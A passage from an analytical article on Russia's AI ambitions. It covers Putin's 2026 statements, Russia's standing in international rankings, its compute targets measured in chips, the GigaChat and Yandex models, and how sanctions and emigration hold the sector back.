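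Putin also said that the cost of the most advanced foundation models keeps rising, RIA Novosti reported. This is a problem for a country that wants to keep building its own models, and a practical reason to look for advantages elsewhere.

His proposals were mostly about infrastructure and use:

- large and small nuclear power plants to supply AI, which *Kommersant* reported as an instruction
- data centres that the state and private investors would build together
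- a screen on smartphones that lets people choose their AI app, which would presumably help Russian apps against preinstalled foreign ones

The last two are from *Vedomosti*, which also reported his hope that AI could make up for Russia's limited population. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) describes the general aim as adopting AI in every area of the economy and of people's lives.

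### The advantage claimed after Shenzhen

A week earlier Putin had sounded much more confident. On 19 November 2026, after a summit with Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said Russia had a global advantage in AI, according to the weekly *Argumenty i Fakty*. He also said the three leaders had discussed the threats from AI.

The paper's summary gives no basis for the advantage. Judging by his earlier speeches, Putin probably meant either Russia's own language models, which he called a competitive advantage in 2023, or its nuclear energy, which he tied to computing power in 2025. Having its own language models sets Russia apart from most countries, but not from the other two at the summit. Nuclear energy is an advantage only if Russia also has the chips to use the electricity. Neither would justify a claim to be ahead of the United States or China, so the statement is better evidence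 of how Putin wanted Russia to appear beside them than of its actual position.

### Two explanations of the shift

Over seven years, Putin's emphasis moved from being among the leaders in AI to having models that nobody else controls, and then to using AI well. Either he changed his mind about what makes a country powerful, or he adjusted his words because Russia is behind in the AI race. Early coverage of the 2026 speech mostly reported it without trying to explain it, so the case for each reading has to come from the speeches and older commentary.

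There is decent evidence that Putin really changed his mind. He had been pressing for mass adoption since 2022, and in 2024 he put the scale of AI use alongside its creation. At a Kremlin meeting in April 2026, he said that AI, digital platforms and autonomous systems were together forming a new model of development, according to Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026). So the November wording was not improvised. Russia is also short of workers, and even a top-ranked model can't ease that shortage until companies use it.

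One argument for an adjustment is that Russia lags in AI. Experts cited by CNA (2020) said that Russia was behind other states in Europe and Asia and did relatively little AI research. The consultancy Kesarev described Russian policy in 2025 as "catch-up development". Neither was writing about the 2026 speech. The dangers Putin names are also evidence, because foreign values, dependence and the off switch are worries for a country that gets its AI from abroad. A president who expected his country to supply the world's AI would have less reason to dwell on them.

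Some facts fit this second reading badly. In 2019 Putin asked only for a place among the leaders, so he had less to retreat from than the 2017 headline implies. In 2024, well into the sanctions, he was still calling for world leadership, and the Shenzhen statement doesn't seem to lower his claims either. He also hasn't settled for using models built by others. www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026) reported that at the April meeting he demanded "the most sovereign" products and wanted Russia to develop and train its own foundation models from start to finish.

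Adjustment still seems to explain more, because it accounts for both the dangers Putin chose and the timing. His strongest language about sovereignty came after Russia lost access to Western technology. But both readings can be true. A government that can't easily get the best models has good reason to notice that other things matter too, and it may be right.

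## How Russia's AI compares with that of other countries

Russia builds its own large language models, but none is among the world's best, and the country places well below the leaders in international AI rankings. The United States and China are far ahead of every other country. Russia also trails many smaller economies, although data on it have become patchy since 2022.

### Country rankings

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares AI activity in 36 countries. Russia ranked 28th in the November 2025 release, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article that the Greek newspaper To Vima carried that December. The release uses data up to 2024 (Fattorini, Maslej et al., *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, 2025).

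*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes the previous version of the ranking, which combined 42 indicators. These included papers, patents and important models, but also internet speed, the number of social media posts about AI, and whether a country had a national AI strategy. The rank is therefore only a loose guide to which countries can build the best models.

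Russia's rank is also less certain than most. Stanford's researchers had data for 79% of the indicators for Russia in 2022 but only 55% in 2023, the lowest share of any country. They filled each gap with the median across countries. This lowers Russia's score where it is above the median and raises it where it is below, as is probably the case for private investment. Several indicators come from LinkedIn, which Russia has blocked since 2016, and the counts of foundation models rely mainly on English-language sources.

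Small changes in the weights can also move a country several places, because scores outside the top few are close together. In the 2023 ranking, only nine points separated the United Kingdom in third place from Singapore in tenth, while the United States led China by thirty. Different weights might put Russia 22nd or 32nd, but it is much harder to find weights that would put it in the top five, where Gref in 2019 hoped it would be.

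The 2024 Global AI Index from Tortoise Media, a British news company, covers more countries. According to SecurityInformed, it compared 83 countries on how they use AI, how they innovate and how much they invest. It counts both total capacity and capacity relative to population and the economy. Reuters reported in December 2024 that Russia ranked 31st, behind its BRICS partners India and Brazil. That is not necessarily a better result than 28th of 36, because the longer list includes dozens of countries with very little AI.

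### Models, computing power and money

Counts of important models come closer to what Putin seemed to mean by leadership. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses a list of "notable" models from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. The report's chart for 2025 shows 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Russia does not appear in it. In 2023 the United States had 61 and China 15.

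The chart covers only selected places, so it does not rule out a Russian model. Epoch AI picks models by hand, based on whether they advanced the state of the art, their historical importance or their citations. A model could serve Russians well without meeting any of these criteria, so the list is a poor measure of Russian AI as a whole but a reasonable measure of leadership.

Epoch AI keeps a second list, of models that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Sber's GigaChat 3 Ultra should easily pass that threshold. It uses about 36 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so it would reach the threshold after about 460 billion tokens. Large models now train on trillions of tokens. Epoch AI's researchers searched non-English media with a particular focus on Chinese sources, and they may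 have missed secretive models, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026). If a list of this kind has few Russian entries, part of the reason may be which sources the researchers searched.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that, as of March 2025, about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance was in the United States and 15% was in China, leaving about 10% for Russia and all other countries combined. At the start of 2019, the US and Chinese shares were about 70% and 20%. The dataset has large gaps, and companies can rent machines abroad, though sanctions make this difficult for Russian ones. A chart by Poleg, with data to August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models, the most capable ones.

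The gap in private money is just as wide. Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture funding in 2024, according to *To Vima*, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion. But this comparison leaves out what Sber and Yandex spend from their own revenue, which matters more in Russia than venture capital does. Experts told *Vedomosti* in November 2026 that Sber's largest model had cost 4–6 billion roubles to develop, very roughly $50–70 million. The bank may thus have spent more on that model than all Russian AI companies raised in venture funding in 2024, and about as much as the federal AI allocation for that year. Total private investment in AI in the United States was far larger, at $67 billion in 2023, according to Fattorini and colleagues.

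### GigaChat and Yandex's models

Sber released GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026, the day of Putin's speech at AI Journey, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the model for free. GigaChat 4 can work as an agent for several hours at a time, planning a task, using software tools and correcting its own mistakes. According to CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* ("Sberbank presented GigaChat 4") (2026), the bank's representatives said that the world's leading models could already work like this and that now a Russian one could too.

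ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), a company announcement, reports good results for GigaChat 4 in Sber's own tests. The model scored 86 points in Russian-language dialogue, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 at 82, and tied for first place with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in general tasks at 87. The other models compared were DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and the French Mistral Large 4. Sber chose both the tests and the competing models, and it included no American model. The results suggest that GigaChat 4 is close to some good Chinese models, but they can't show how far it is from the frontier.

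Sber's GigaChat team compared the previous version, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, with GPT-5, from the American company OpenAI. It reported on Telegram that another AI model, acting as judge, preferred GigaChat's answers in 68.7% of cases. This is weak evidence, because AI judges can favour a certain style or length. The team also reported that GigaChat 3.5 Ultra performed as well on average as DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model from late 2025. GigaChat 3.5 came out after March 2026, so by Sber's own account it was at least a few months behind DeepSeek.

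Russian models do worse on tests that Sber did not design for its own launch. On the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users compare the answers of different models, the best Russian model was 25th in late 2025, behind older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, although Russian developers should have their greatest advantage in Russian. On MERA, a set of Russian-language tests run by the AI Alliance, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra scored 0.712 and ranks 22nd, according to MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026). Its ranks on individual tasks range from 6th to 70th. Sber had advertised the preview of GigaChat 3 Ultra as first on MERA with a lower score, 0.683. Either many models overtook it within months or Sber's claim covered a narrower group of models. GigaChat 4 is newer than both results and may do better.

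The evidence that GigaChat was developed independently is stronger than the evidence that it is a leading model. GigaChat 3 Ultra's design borrows from DeepSeek V3, but Sber trained the model from scratch on its own collection of text, according to *GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview (702B-A36B)*, a page by Sber's developers, ai-sage. For version 3.5, they made larger changes to the architecture and cut the model from about 700 billion parameters to 432 billion. They also published checkpoints, or snapshots of the model during training, which are listed in the model card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* and let outsiders check part of the claim that the model is Sber's own work.

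Other Russian developers start from Chinese models, as T-Bank did when it adapted Alibaba's Qwen to make its T-pro models. Mamedov and colleagues (2025), who built the competing model GigaChat, complain in *GigaChat Family* that Yandex is not transparent about how it trains YandexGPT. Yandex itself said in early 2025 that it had started YandexGPT 5 Pro from the open weights of Qwen 2.5. It has since released newer models under the name Alice AI. Building on a downloaded model addresses Putin's worry that a foreign supplier could cut off access, but it does less for his worry about values, because Alibaba chose the original training data.

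Estimates of the overall lag vary with who is speaking. Gref said in 2025 that the vast majority of Russian industries were "millions of light years away from AI", but he was referring to their use of AI, not the quality of Sber's models. Russian officials maintain that domestic models rival foreign ones and are improving fast. Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive who left in 2022, told the *Journal* that Russia was "years behind" and could not catch up. His estimate looks too pessimistic for language models, if Sber's scores are even roughly right, but it is more plausible for chips and data centres.

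### How many chips make one exaflops

Russia's national AI strategy sets a 2030 compute target of one exaflops, or 10¹⁸ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 AI chip that researchers often use as a unit for comparing computing power, performs about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training AI. At that rate, the target is equivalent to about 1,010 H100s.

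The answer depends on numerical precision, and AI models tolerate low precision much better than climate simulations, for example. The table uses Nvidia's peak speeds for the H100 and the newer B200.

| Precision | Typical use | H100 chips for one exaflops | B200 chips for one exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | Scientific simulation | 14,900 | 27,000 |
| 16-bit | Training AI models | 1,010 | 440 |
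| 8-bit | Training and running AI models | 505 | 220 |
| 4-bit | Running AI models | Not supported | 110 |

The newer chip is worse at 64-bit arithmetic because Nvidia gave up some of that ability in favour of AI.

The strategy's baseline of 0.073 exaflops for 2022 suggests which row applies. In November 2022 Russia had seven machines in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that uses 64-bit arithmetic, and their measured speeds add up to about 0.074 exaflops. Officials probably based the baseline on the same kind of measurement. If they still count this way, the target is equivalent to about 15,000 H100s, or somewhat more because real machines fall short of peak speed.

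Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 200,000 chips of the H100's generation in early 2025. Measured in 64-bit arithmetic, Russia's 2030 target for the whole country is equivalent to 15,000 such chips, or about one thirteenth of that single site. Measured in 16-bit arithmetic, it is about one two-hundredth.

Russia's planned growth is also slow. Going from 0.073 exaflops to 1 over eight years requires growth of about 39% a year. According to Stanford HAI, world AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and has reached the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. At that rate, world capacity grows proportionally more in one year than Russia plans to grow its own in three.

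### Why Russia fell behind

Russia was already behind in AI before it invaded Ukraine, as Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Fortune (2022) a month after the invasion. In its *Artificial Intelligence Almanac* (2021), which covers the end of 2020, the NTI Competence Center for Artificial Intelligence, a Russian think tank, recommended spending three to five times as much on research.

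Russia's limited supply of private capital is an older weakness. In 2020 the Russian stock market was worth 45% of GDP, against 80% in China and 195% in the United States, according to *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, by the economist Aleksei Kiselev (2026). Russia's spending on research and development has barely changed as a share of GDP since 2010. Kiselev traces both problems to weak property rights and courts. He quotes the remark "You want the milk without the cow," which Loren Graham, a historian of Russian science, made in 2016 about Russia's hopes for technology.

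Graham's point explains much of why Russian inventions seldom become large businesses. Kiselev goes further and argues that regimes in which a small circle holds all the power are destined for technological stagnation. China is a serious counterexample, because it has one ruling party and no independent courts but is second in the world in AI. It also has a huge home market, far more capital than Russia and its own chip industry, so Russia's politics can't be the whole explanation.

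After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States banned sales of advanced chips to Russia, including some foreign products made with American equipment or software. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan followed, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which had been making some of the best Russian-designed chips, stopped deliveries. By 2024 Russia's imports of graphics processors and other chips essential for AI were 84% below their pre-war level, according to the *Journal*'s analysis of United Nations trade data. Russian chipmakers hope to produce 28-nanometre chips at home by 2030, while American companies are moving to 2 nanometres, several generations ahead.

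Russian companies still get some chips through middlemen. China and Hong Kong supplied 22% of Russia's recorded imports of these parts in 2021 and 92% in 2024. Smuggled chips may not show up in trade statistics, so the true fall in imports is probably smaller than 84%. Podorozhnyy says the crucial problem is buying chips "at scale". Training a large model takes thousands of fast chips in one network, so a middleman who can sell only a few dozen is little help.

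Russian officials have said that at least 100,000 IT workers left the country in 2022 and did not return, and the Labour Ministry expects a shortage of more than 400,000 by 2030. Anna Fedosova, an entrepreneur who moved to Prague, estimates that 70% to 80% of the most talented AI workers have left, but this is a personal guess about a group that is hard to define. Nebius, a Dutch company set up by Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, is a better-documented case. In 2025 it signed a multi-billion-dollar deal to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Kiselev argues that no company based in Russia could have won that deal.

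### What Russia does well

Nebius is also evidence of how good Russian engineers are. Russia has a long tradition of teaching mathematics and programming, and its pupils regularly win medals at international olympiads. ITWeb reported that more than half of the 16,000 competitors in Sber's 2026 AI contest for schoolchildren and students came from Russia. This training gives Russia a chance to build good models with few chips, but only if enough of the people it trains stay and have computers to work on.

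Russia also has its own internet companies, as OODA Loop's *In the global AI boom, Russia is conspicuously absent* points out. Few countries outside the United States and China have a search engine to rival Google. Yandex can offer its assistant, Alice, to millions of people who already use its search engine and smart speakers, and Sber can do the same with its banking customers. This is an advantage for spreading AI at home, which Putin now stresses, but it has not led to much success abroad. Kiselev calls GigaChat a niche product for the domestic market, particularly the state sector.

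Energy is a more doubtful advantage. Russia has plenty of gas and nuclear power but, for now, too few chips to run on it. *Vedomosti* reported in November 2026 that the Energy Ministry wanted data centres to pay for the power they reserve even if they don't use it, which suggests that some reserve more than they need.

The best evidence that Russia can do a lot with limited AI comes from the war in Ukraine. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that can find and choose targets by itself. It ran on a small Nvidia computer module, an American product that Russia is not supposed to be able to buy. Such software has to recognise vehicles or terrain in camera images, which a model far smaller than GigaChat can do on one cheap board.

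Russia can put AI to deadly use without leading in it. Export controls hold back its data centres but do much less to stop its drones. Ukraine, which also has no frontier models, has built drones with similar abilities. Putin predicted in 2017 that a side whose drones had been destroyed would have to surrender, but after more than four years of war neither side has run out of them.
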